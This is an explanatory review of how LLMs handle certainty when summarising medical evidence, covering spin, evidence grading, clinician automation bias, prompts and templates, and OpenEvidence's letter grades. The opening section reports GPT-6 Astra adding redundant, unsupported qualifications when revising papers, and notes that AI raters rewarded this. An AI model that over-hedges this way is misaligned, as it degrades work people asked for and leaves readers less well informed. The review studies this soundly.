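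Some recent OpenAI models have become too cautious when they revise scientific writing. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs by having them rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. It counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as a warning that a result did not establish a conclusion. In the paragraphs that analysed results, the human-written originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's rewrites had 0.08 and GPT-6 Astra's had 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 8%. Two doctoral students checked its changes against the full papers and judged that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but that most of the extra qualifications were redundant.

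The models added no such qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph, but when asked to make it scientifically accurate, without any mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, by contrast, a request for accuracy made most of the older models' summaries of abstracts broader. The tasks differed too much to show that newer models respond differently to such requests, but an instruction that makes one model too cautious may not keep another from overgeneralizing.

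A vague warning on every finding doesn't make up for a missing certainty rating, because a clinician can't tell which findings the reviewers doubted. Liao and colleagues also found that AI reviewers gave the heavily qualified rewrites higher scores, while human readers in a small study found them harder to read. Developers who train models on LLM ratings may therefore encourage unnecessary caution, just as those who train on human ratings may encourage unwarranted confidence.

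### Sources that already overstate

An LLM can also repeat spin (reporting that flatters a treatment) from its source. An abstract might stress a favourable secondary result when the main one showed no significant difference. Spin is common in abstracts, which are often all that a search tool can read. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. In the healthcare journal that Thelwall examined, the LLM rated the main claim as even stronger in the abstract than in the conclusions.

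*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin misleads LLMs. It used 30 abstracts containing spin, all from cancer trials with no significant difference in any main outcome, and 30 matching versions from which earlier researchers had removed the spin. One trial compared a new drug with an old one for advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), so the new drug could have been somewhat better or somewhat worse. The original abstract concluded that the new drug was "at least as effective", while the neutral version concluded that it "was not more effective".

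In one study, 22 LLMs rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they scored treatments 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, the difference for clinicians and other experts was 0.71 points, and every LLM was more susceptible to spin than these experts were.

The neutral versions may account for part of the gap. Many readers would take "was not more effective" to mean that the trial had ruled out a benefit, although the interval allows for one. An LLM that trusted both abstracts completely would overestimate the benefit in the spun version and underestimate the possible benefit in the neutral one, because it would follow each abstract's conclusion instead of the numbers. The editors also changed which results some abstracts reported, so the two versions sometimes differed in more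 than wording.

The LLMs also kept the spin when asked to rewrite the abstracts in plain language. Three LLMs then rated the treatments' benefit from these summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. These differences were close to those for the abstracts themselves, but it isn't clear whether the LLMs added any spin of their own. No human readers rated the summaries.

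LLMs could often recognise spin when asked, but they did not take it into account when rating a treatment's benefit unless the prompt made them. Their average accuracy at recognising spin was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet even for LLMs with accuracy above 80%, spin affected ratings of benefit more than it did for the experts. When a single prompt told the LLMs to look for spin before rating the treatment, the average difference between ratings with and without spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. For example, GPT-4o mini scored an abstract about a test for abnormal cervical cells 7 with spin and 3 without, but 4 and 2 when it had to check for spin first.

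When the researchers repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, the effect was smaller (1.99 points) and checking for spin first helped less. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions this time and may not have removed all the spin. The models tested are also old now, and none of the evidence shows how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

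Spin could also affect LLMs during training. Datasets for training summarisers commonly pair a scientific article with its abstract, which serves as the example of a good summary. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) scored 10,000 biomedical abstracts on how well the article supported them. Most scored well on some measures, but quality varied, and the four automatic measures often differed on which abstracts were poor. Training on the better-supported abstracts produced better summarisers than training on the same number of random ones. LLMs could therefore plausibly learn to overstate from abstracts, but the scores measured factual support in general, not certainty specifically.

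### Whether LLMs register the strength of evidence

An LLM might internally represent how well the evidence supports a claim, even if its output never includes this. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) looked for such a representation in 22 open-weight LLMs with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using 20,611 medical claims graded high, moderate, low or very low.

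As an LLM processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict something about the sentence, in this case the evidence grade. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the weights on some of the claims and tested the probe on 3,093 others, without changing the LLM. He also asked each LLM directly to grade the evidence behind each claim.

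He measured the probe with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a claim with a particular grade, such as "low", a higher score for that grade than it gives a claim without it, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC for the 22 LLMs was 71.8%.

The LLMs' stated grades were much worse. The median LLM was right 22.2% of the time, while random guessing among four grades would score 25%. Eight worked examples made no real difference. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the correct ones (−0.03, compared with 0.34 for the probe). Six of the 22 LLMs gave no usable answers without examples. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that LLMs carry a signal about the strength of evidence but do not express it.

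That conclusion needs heavy qualification, and he supplies much of it himself. The signal mostly reflects vocabulary. A simple program that counted words and word fragments in the claims, without an LLM, reached an AUROC of 78.9%, and adding the activations didn't improve it for any of the 22 models. When he trained the probe on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the AUROC fell to 52.0%, about the same as guessing. A probe that had learned to recognize evidence strength in general should have kept working, so this one seems to have learned which words go with which grades in this collection.

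In the median LLM, the probe was also slightly less accurate than a rule that always answered "low". It chose the right grade for 47.0% of claims, well above the 25% for random guessing, but the rule would have been right for 49% because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low".

The larger problem is that the answer key contained no GRADE ratings. About 96% of the graded claims (19,870) came from a database of individual trials. The study ranked these trials from lowest to highest estimated risk of bias and labelled the top band "moderate", the middle "low" and the bottom "very low". These labels compare trials with each other, whereas GRADE rates a body of evidence. An LLM that saw only a one-sentence finding could not know how the trial ranked against thousands of others, so an answer marked wrong may have been sensible. The remaining claims included USPSTF recommendations, for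 which the study treated a D (advice against a service) and an I statement (insufficient evidence) as the same "very low" grade.

The study is still a good reason not to trust a grade that one of these LLMs makes up for an isolated claim. It provides little evidence about whether an LLM can report a rating printed in the review it is summarising. Gumus's agents usually reported the rating correctly, but they often worded the finding too strongly for it.

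Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, found a similar weakness when LLMs put numbers into words. They gave nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions about events such as cancer, floods and severe drug reactions. Each LLM had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. The LLMs usually gave the same answer to the same question, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the LLMs the exact likelihood and a measure of certainty, which left them nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem.

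The scoring may exaggerate the failure. It penalised an LLM for not using all seven phrases, but even the least certain predictions in the test were fairly precise, so it was reasonable never to choose "completely uncertain". Still, if LLMs have difficulty choosing words to match a known level of certainty, that would help to explain Gumus's results.

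## Does a missing qualifier change what clinicians decide?

A missing qualifier can harm a patient only if a clinician reads the finding as more certain than it is and therefore makes a worse decision than they would have made with the full summary. Randomised trials show that wording changes how clinicians judge a treatment, and that faulty AI advice changes their answers. But none of these trials gave clinicians the same AI summary with and without its certainty rating, and nobody appears to have documented a patient harmed in this way.

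### What clinicians read into the wording

The best evidence on wording comes from a trial that predates LLMs. Boutron and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial's abstract either with spin or without it. The clinicians did not know what the researchers were testing. Yun and colleagues later gave the same abstracts to LLMs.

The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that clinicians rated the treatment's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 3.6 on average when the abstract contained spin and 2.9 when it did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be trivial. Clinicians who read the version with spin also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so they seem to have noticed a problem with it and still rated the treatment as more beneficial. They were also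 more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3), which would have given them a chance to correct their first impression.

This trial can't isolate the effect of deleting "may", because spin covers more than missing qualifiers and some of the neutral abstracts also reported different results. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, tested individual words in a German-language survey of 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students. Respondents compared statements that a drug "causes" improved life expectancy, "could" improve it, or "is associated with" improved life expectancy.

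Almost all the physicians (93%) ranked "could" below "causes". Most clinicians therefore notice this kind of hedge, and an LLM that deletes it removes information they would have used. Medical journals use "associated with" to signal that a finding comes from observational research and may not be causal, but 40% of the physicians ranked it level with "causes". For those readers, a summary that kept the phrase would still overstate the finding.

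The survey also asked respondents what they would do about a treatment if a guideline made a strong or weak recommendation for or against it ("weak" is the older name for "conditional"). The table shows the physicians' answers.

| Recommendation | All-or-nothing answers | Average number they would treat out of 100 eligible patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, for | 86% would treat all | 87.5 |
| Weak, for | 9% would treat all | 45.0 |
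| Weak, against | 44% would treat none | 18.3 |
| Strong, against | 90% would treat none | 7.3 |

Taken at face value, the survey results mean that an LLM that turned a conditional recommendation for a drug into a strong one would lead physicians to treat about 42 more of every 100 eligible patients. The real effect is probably smaller. Respondents saw all four recommendations in a row, which encouraged them to give different answers, and they had no details of a drug or a patient. They also reported intentions, which may differ from what they do in a clinic. The survey didn't include a recommendation without a stated strength, so it doesn't show what physicians assume when a summary leaves the strength out.

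Physicians agreed far less about weak recommendations than about strong ones. Given a weak recommendation for a treatment, most would treat between 30 and 80 of the 100 patients. About a quarter of all respondents felt unable to give a number. The word "weak" may be part of the problem. In *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals*, an interview study, some participants took it to mean "a failure" or "less important" and said they would be less likely to follow such a recommendation.

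To correct the misunderstanding, the researchers added a sentence explaining that a weak recommendation applies to most patients but may depend on circumstances and values, but it didn't help. They then marked strong recommendations with a filled circle and weak ones with a faded circle. Most participants found the symbols confusing or unnecessary, or thought they were bullet points. A summary can therefore report the strength of a recommendation correctly and still be misunderstood.

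### What clinicians do with faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

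Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

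Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the results don't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A physician can check a wrong diagnosis against the patient's symptoms on the same page, but one who reads "the drug reduces strokes" without the evidence rating has nothing there to check it against. A missing qualifier could therefore be harder to catch than the errors in this trial, though it would often do less damage because many findings with a missing rating are true.

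Explaining an AI's recommendations may not protect clinicians from its errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of LLM second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

An experiment that showed physicians cited sources comes closer to how clinicians use evidence tools. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, an LLM system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

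Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they used CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice. Physicians were much more likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions (92%) where no cited passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where at least one did.

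Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can concern the right disease and drug but lack the evidence needed to answer correctly. A summary that omits a qualifier creates a similar problem for the reader. If the summary says that a drug reduces strokes and cites a review that found fewer strokes, a quick look at the review will seem to confirm the claim.

These numbers are small, and the researchers observed how supportive the citations seemed but did not vary it. The wrong answers with convincing passages may have been more plausible to begin with, so physicians might have accepted many of them without any citations. A trial could test this by attaching good, irrelevant or no citations to the same answers.

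How common automation bias looks also depends on which decisions are counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with help from an AI system that was not an LLM. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and could do no harm. Physicians using CORA gave way in 65% of the decisions in which they faced its well-cited errors. Counted on the same basis as the 7%, the figure for CORA would be about 2% (17 of 736). Both measures are useful, since the 2% describes the risk per question and the 65% shows how well clinicians work as a safeguard when the AI is wrong.

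The same pathology study tested time pressure, which is normal in a clinic. Experts in a hurry did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it, their estimates seemed to be further from the truth.

### Whether greater trust is deserved

Atomic fact-checking increases clinicians' trust in AI recommendations by splitting each recommendation into separate claims and linking each claim to the guideline that supports it. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) tested the method on cancer treatment recommendations in a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 trust ratings. The proportion of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for traditional ways of making AI advice transparent.

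A rise in trust is good only if the advice is right. Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. If the method raised trust equally for right and wrong recommendations, clinicians would trust about 7 of the 10 wrong ones instead of about 3. If it helped clinicians spot the wrong ones, they would trust fewer than 3. Overall trust could rise from 26.9% to 66.5% in either case, because most of the ratings would be for the 90 correct recommendations.

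Like other fact-checkers that split a text into statements, this method can miss omissions. An accurate but incomplete sentence about the invented drug would pass, and its link to a real guideline would give the clinician a new reason to trust it. The link could also help, since a clinician who opened the guideline might find the rating beside the finding. Whether the method makes omissions more or less dangerous depends on how often clinicians open the link and read the text around the finding.

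Clinicians can be reassured by information they haven't absorbed. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians results from a simulated randomised trial alongside a machine-learning model's predictions, for 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Physicians rated the model as more reliable after viewing information about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed. Similarly, a certainty rating such as "GRADE: low" might make a summary look rigorous to a reader who doesn't take in what "low" means.

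### Harm to patients

The best-known case of doctors treating weak evidence as settled did not involve AI. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. No trial had shown that the drugs saved lives. It seemed obvious that they would, because patients with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly and the drugs suppressed the beats. In GRADE's terms, the evidence about deaths was indirect, because the studies had measured heartbeats.

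The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the two drugs with placebo in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Echt and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients who took them.

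A summary written before the trial could truthfully have stated that flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Without a note that the drug's effect on survival was unknown, a doctor could easily have taken this as a reason to prescribe it. But the trial doesn't show that missing caveats caused the prescribing. Doctors had a persuasive theory about how the drugs worked, and some may have prescribed them even though they knew the effect on survival was unknown.

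There appears to be no documented case of a patient harmed because an AI summary left out a qualifier. The nearest examples are errors that researchers caught in tests. For instance, OpenEvidence stated a dangerously high dose when the Wisconsin team tested it, but that error was a wrong number rather than an omission.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the omissions are harmless, because this kind of harm would be hard to notice. If a patient on the invented drug had a serious bleed, the doctor would see a known side effect of a drug that a guideline suggests. Nobody would have an obvious reason to check whether the summary the doctor read months earlier mentioned low certainty. More broadly, Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, told Harvard Medical School that there is limited information on how doctors' use of AI is affecting patients. The study did not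 address that question.

### The case against more qualifiers

A summary with too many qualifiers could lead to worse decisions than one with too few. A doctor who has two minutes to find an answer may not finish a paragraph of caveats, and may learn to skip them, especially if every answer has the same ones.

General warnings seem to be a poor substitute for specific ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of LLMs on people looking for health information, who were not clinicians. Those who saw a warning trusted LLMs less and were less willing to follow their advice. The researchers had expected the warnings to make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM, but confidence was about the same with a warning (3.85 out of 5) as without one (3.97). The experiment didn't test more specific messages, such as a certainty rating for a single finding.

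Accurate qualifiers can also deter doctors from giving useful treatment. Most informed patients would choose a treatment that a panel conditionally recommends, but in the survey by Griebenow and colleagues, physicians would on average have given it to only 45 of 100 eligible patients. When a weak recommendation went against a treatment, 44% of the physicians would have given it to nobody, although a substantial minority of informed patients would want it. If these intentions carry over to practice, some patients miss treatment they would have chosen because their doctor knew how strong the recommendation was but misunderstood what that meant. This is a serious objection to adding labels alone, but a weaker reason to leave the strength out, because a doctor who doesn't know that a recommendation is conditional has no prompt to ask what the patient wants.

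Some evidence suggests that clinicians also supply the missing caution themselves. The biomedical researchers surveyed by Peters and colleagues read sweeping statements more narrowly than laypeople did. Spin changed clinicians' ratings of benefit far less than it changed LLMs' ratings. The physicians in the CORA study were very good at rejecting wrong answers when the citations looked poor.

But the *JAMA* study found that clinicians often ask about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic adds that physicians within ten years of graduating used OpenEvidence most, relative to their share of the workforce. Clinicians presumably look things up because they don't know the answer, so those with the least background knowledge may rely most on the summary.

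Questions outside a clinician's specialty may still be routine for that clinician. Emergency medicine had the highest share of these questions, but emergency doctors treat heart attacks, broken bones and infections every day. It is also unclear whether inexperience makes clinicians worse at reading qualifiers. In the German-language survey, years of practice made no difference to how physicians ranked "causes", "could" and "associated with".

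A label saying "AI" can't be relied on to make doctors look for missing caveats. In a randomised study reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist. That may be reasonable if the advice was equally good.

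Expertise also has limits within a clinician's own field. A stroke specialist may know that trials of the invented drug were small and guess that the benefit is uncertain, but is much less likely to know about the dropouts. General scepticism can't replace that information, because a sceptical reader would be equally doubtful of large, well-run trials that showed a clear benefit.

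## Can prompts, templates or displayed grades keep the qualifiers in?

Even a sceptical clinician can't work out a missing rating, so the summary has to include it. Developers can instruct an LLM to keep qualifiers, give it a form with a field for each one, or display a separate grade beside its answer. Instructions help, but LLMs still drop many qualifiers. A form makes a missing rating visible, unless the LLM fills the field with a guess. The displayed grades that OpenEvidence introduced in July 2026 have no published validation.

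### Telling the LLM to keep the uncertainty

The most detailed test of such an instruction used patient notes, not research evidence. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) used 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. The researchers used software with fixed rules and word lists to find 9,184 places where a phrase such as "cannot exclude" applied to a condition such as pneumonia, and sorted the phrases into five levels.

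| Level | Typical phrases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

Three LLMs rewrote each document as a short handover summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. A plain prompt described only the task, while a guarded prompt also told the LLM to use only information in the source, keep the level of detail, and not turn uncertain or hedged statements into definite ones.

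The table shows the results with the plain prompt, then with the guarded one. The last two columns give the percentage of conditions that the new text still mentioned.

| LLM and task | Condition still mentioned | Same level of certainty | Became a definite statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handover | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handover | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
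| gpt-oss-120b, handover | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

The guarded prompt helped every LLM on both tasks, but even in the best case more than a third of the conditions did not keep their original level of certainty. Smaller shifts towards certainty affected at most 6% of the conditions, and extra hedging affected about 2%. The published categories do not account for another 7% to 16%.

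Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of original expressions that survived intact. For Claude Haiku 4.5's handover summaries, this was 24% with the plain prompt and 42% with the guarded one. A short summary should leave some conditions out, so the other 58% is not an error rate.

The rates are rough. More than a third of the expressions are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", and Du and colleagues don't report separately how well "possible" or "probable" survived. Two of the researchers checked 891 expressions and judged about 82% correctly extracted. Some phrases, including "possible" and "could be", appear in the word lists for two levels. But these problems affect both prompts, so the improvement is more trustworthy than the percentages. It is less clear which instruction produced the improvement. The request to preserve detail may have led to longer summaries, which have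 more room for qualifiers.

Failure to recognise uncertainty does not fully explain the LLMs' errors. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly, it chose the right level of uncertainty for 78% of 500 expressions, although it often confused "probable" with "possible". A developer who relied on a standard score of similarity between the source and the new text could miss the losses, because that score was between 82% and 86% throughout and the guarded prompt raised it by only about two points.

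These rates don't apply to evidence summaries, because the sources were patient notes. But the general result agrees with the experiments by Belem and colleagues, in which an instruction to preserve certainty helped but fell far short of solving the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee's vaguer request to avoid inaccuracies made most LLMs' summaries broader. A prompt should therefore name the qualifiers to keep, and developers should expect it to fail fairly often.

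### Giving each qualifier its own field

In a template, the developer fixes the headings and the LLM fills in the blanks. Human reviewers already work this way. The criteria in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* call for them to present their ratings in evidence tables. A summary for clinicians could use similar fields. This table shows those fields filled in for the invented drug from two possible sources, a guideline that uses GRADE and an older systematic review that doesn't rate certainty.

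| Field | From the guideline | From the older review |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults under 75 with an irregular heartbeat | Adults under 75 with an irregular heartbeat |
| Effect on strokes | 80 per 1,000 with the drug, 100 with placebo | 80 per 1,000 with the drug, 100 with placebo |
| 95% confidence interval | 60 to 107 per 1,000 | 60 to 107 per 1,000 |
| Certainty about strokes | Low | Not rated in source |
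| Reasons for the rating | Wide interval; many patients dropped out | None, because the source has no rating |
| Harms | About 10 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 (moderate certainty) | About 10 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 (not rated in source) |
| Recommendation | Conditional, for the drug | None in source |

"Not rated in source" means that the source contains no rating, so the summary hasn't left one out. It is different from "very low", which is a rating reviewers give after examining the evidence. If the tool was given only an abstract, the field should read "no rating in abstract", since the full review may contain one.

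A compulsory field can also lead an LLM to guess. Wang and Chen required GPT-5 to fill in a field for evidence quality from the question alone, and most of its entries were wrong. The form had no option to record that the LLM had not seen the abstract. A safer form would accept a rating only if the LLM could quote it from the source, and would otherwise enter "not rated in source" or "source not checked".

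Even when the certainty field is filled in correctly, the sentence beside it can overstate the finding. The agents in *EvidenceAgentBench* sometimes stated roughly the right certainty but worded the finding too strongly. Ordinary software could prevent this mismatch by generating the sentence from the rating, so that "low" always produces "may reduce strokes".

No GRADE phrase is right when the source has no rating, because "reduces strokes" implies high certainty and "may reduce strokes" implies low. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, sensibly used GRADE's wording where a review had rated the evidence and otherwise reported only the statistical difference. For the invented drug, an unrated result would read: "In the trials, 80 per 1,000 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 100 per 1,000 on placebo. The difference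 was not statistically significant." The confidence interval should stay beside the second sentence, because some readers will otherwise conclude that the drug has no effect.

### From TrialsSummarizer to guideline software

Template filling for medical evidence is older than the current LLMs. Ramprasad, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials*, presented a prototype called TrialsSummarizer. It found trials on a question, ranked them by sample size and risk of bias, and summarised the top five. First it extracted four kinds of text from each trial: the population, the interventions, the outcomes and the main finding. A separate part of the model handled each kind, and the system combined their predictions to choose the next word:

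probability of a word = sum over the four parts of (weight of the part × probability from that part)

The weights showed which kind of text had most influenced each word. A user who doubted the word "effective" could click on it to see the findings behind it. To fill a blank in a template, the system drew words only from the relevant part and stopped when the weights shifted to another part.

The templates set the direction of the effect. In one example, the system wrongly stated that chloroquine was effective against COVID-19. The user corrected this by switching to a "no effect" template, which worked only because the user had checked the trials. Switching templates would not have preserved a certainty rating, because certainty was not one of the four kinds of text.

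Ramprasad and colleagues concluded that the technology was not ready for use, because the models added unsupported statements. In one case, a version without templates added the caveat that there was no consensus on the best dose of the flu drug oseltamivir, although nothing in the text from the trials suggested this. The researchers demonstrated the system on a few examples but did not test whether it helped users.

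A recent successor, *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026), shows that even structured fields can lose information without anyone noticing. Its system of LLM agents helps experts write guidelines. Two agents separately extract data from each study into fields based on the clinical question, and another agent compares the results and sends any differences to an expert. The extracted data were 98% accurate on 12 sets of evidence from eye-care guidelines by NICE, which writes national guidelines for England.

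Every remaining error was a missing number. The comparing agent checked only for mismatches, so it did not flag these gaps. When the researchers used a single agent, without the experts or the comparison, 14.7% of the data were missing. A field is therefore compulsory only if the software rejects a blank. No published experiment appears to compare templates with free text on how often an LLM's summaries keep certainty ratings.

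### OpenEvidence's letter grades

A tool can also assign its own grade to the evidence and show it next to the answer. OpenEvidence (2026) introduced a feature that does this, EvidenceGrade, on 10 July 2026. The company describes it as a new method that builds on GRADE and covers the many questions that have no formal appraisal.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* explains how the feature works. The software first checks whether it can grade the question, then scores each paper it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. It weighs the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question. It then gives the answer a letter grade.

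| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes or moderate imprecision |
| C | Weaker sources such as expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
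| D | Case reports, preclinical research or reasoning from how a treatment works |
| U | The software can't assign a grade |

These letters don't match GRADE's levels exactly. Observational evidence about a treatment can get a B, described as "moderate" evidence, but GRADE normally starts such evidence at low certainty. Guidelines with strong recommendations can support an A, but panels occasionally make strong recommendations from low-certainty evidence, as with rapid antibiotics for severe infection. The invented drug could plausibly get a B for moderate imprecision or a C for several serious limitations. Either way, one letter for the whole answer could not show that certainty is low for strokes and moderate for bleeds.

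Clinicians may also confuse EvidenceGrade's D, which means only that there is minimal evidence, with the USPSTF's D, which is advice against a service.

OpenEvidence calls the feature a "starting point" that clinicians will help to improve. Neither its announcement nor Fierce Healthcare's article gives figures on how often the grades match expert ratings, and outside evaluations don't supply them either. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covers studies found up to January 2026, six months before the launch. Lotan and colleagues checked whether references existed, not whether grades were right.

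The company could test the feature with Cochrane reviews, which it already displays through a partnership. It would first have to decide which letter corresponds to which GRADE level. It could then hide each review, have the feature grade the remaining evidence and compare the letter with the reviewers' ratings. Until someone publishes such a test, a clinician can use the letter as a rough guide to the kind of studies behind an answer, but not as a substitute for a reviewer's rating.

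### Grading a paper and grading a body of evidence

GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together, so scoring each paper separately is not enough. A reader can find a trial's dropouts in its own report, but can see inconsistency only by comparing several trials, and publication bias concerns studies that may be missing altogether. Ten well-run trials can each deserve a good score and still leave low certainty because their results contradict each other. Conversely, the small trials of bystander CPR showed a benefit only once reviewers pooled them.

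LLMs have done fairly well at judging single trials. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Pro was 83% accurate at assessing risk of bias in trials from five systematic reviews, better than the human reviewers. However, the researchers built the answer key from both GPT's and humans' judgements, which may have favoured GPT. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that LLMs matched Cochrane's overall judgement in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned a treatment, and in 70% for the effect of adhering to it.

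Software ratings of whole bodies of evidence still often differ from experts' ratings. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested URSE, which uses fixed rules rather than an LLM, on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE matched the human ratings 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning a perfect match.

GUIDE gives the best recent figures for LLMs. Its certainty ratings matched NICE's for 86% of the evidence when a specialist could correct them, but only 69% when a single GPT-4.1 agent worked alone. Agreement on risk of bias fell from 83% to 70%. The specialist's corrections may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also removed the other agents. Both versions received NICE's own materials for each step, so the 69% doesn't include the effect of missing a study in the search. Human raters also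 disagree with each other, so some mismatches may be reasonable differences of opinion.

High agreement on one part of GRADE can be misleading. GUIDE with experts matched NICE on inconsistency 89% of the time, but if few bodies of evidence are inconsistent, a system that never reports inconsistency will also match most ratings. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is a harder test because it penalises both missed cases and false alarms. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvidenceGRADEr, a 2023 language model, had an F1 score of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency.

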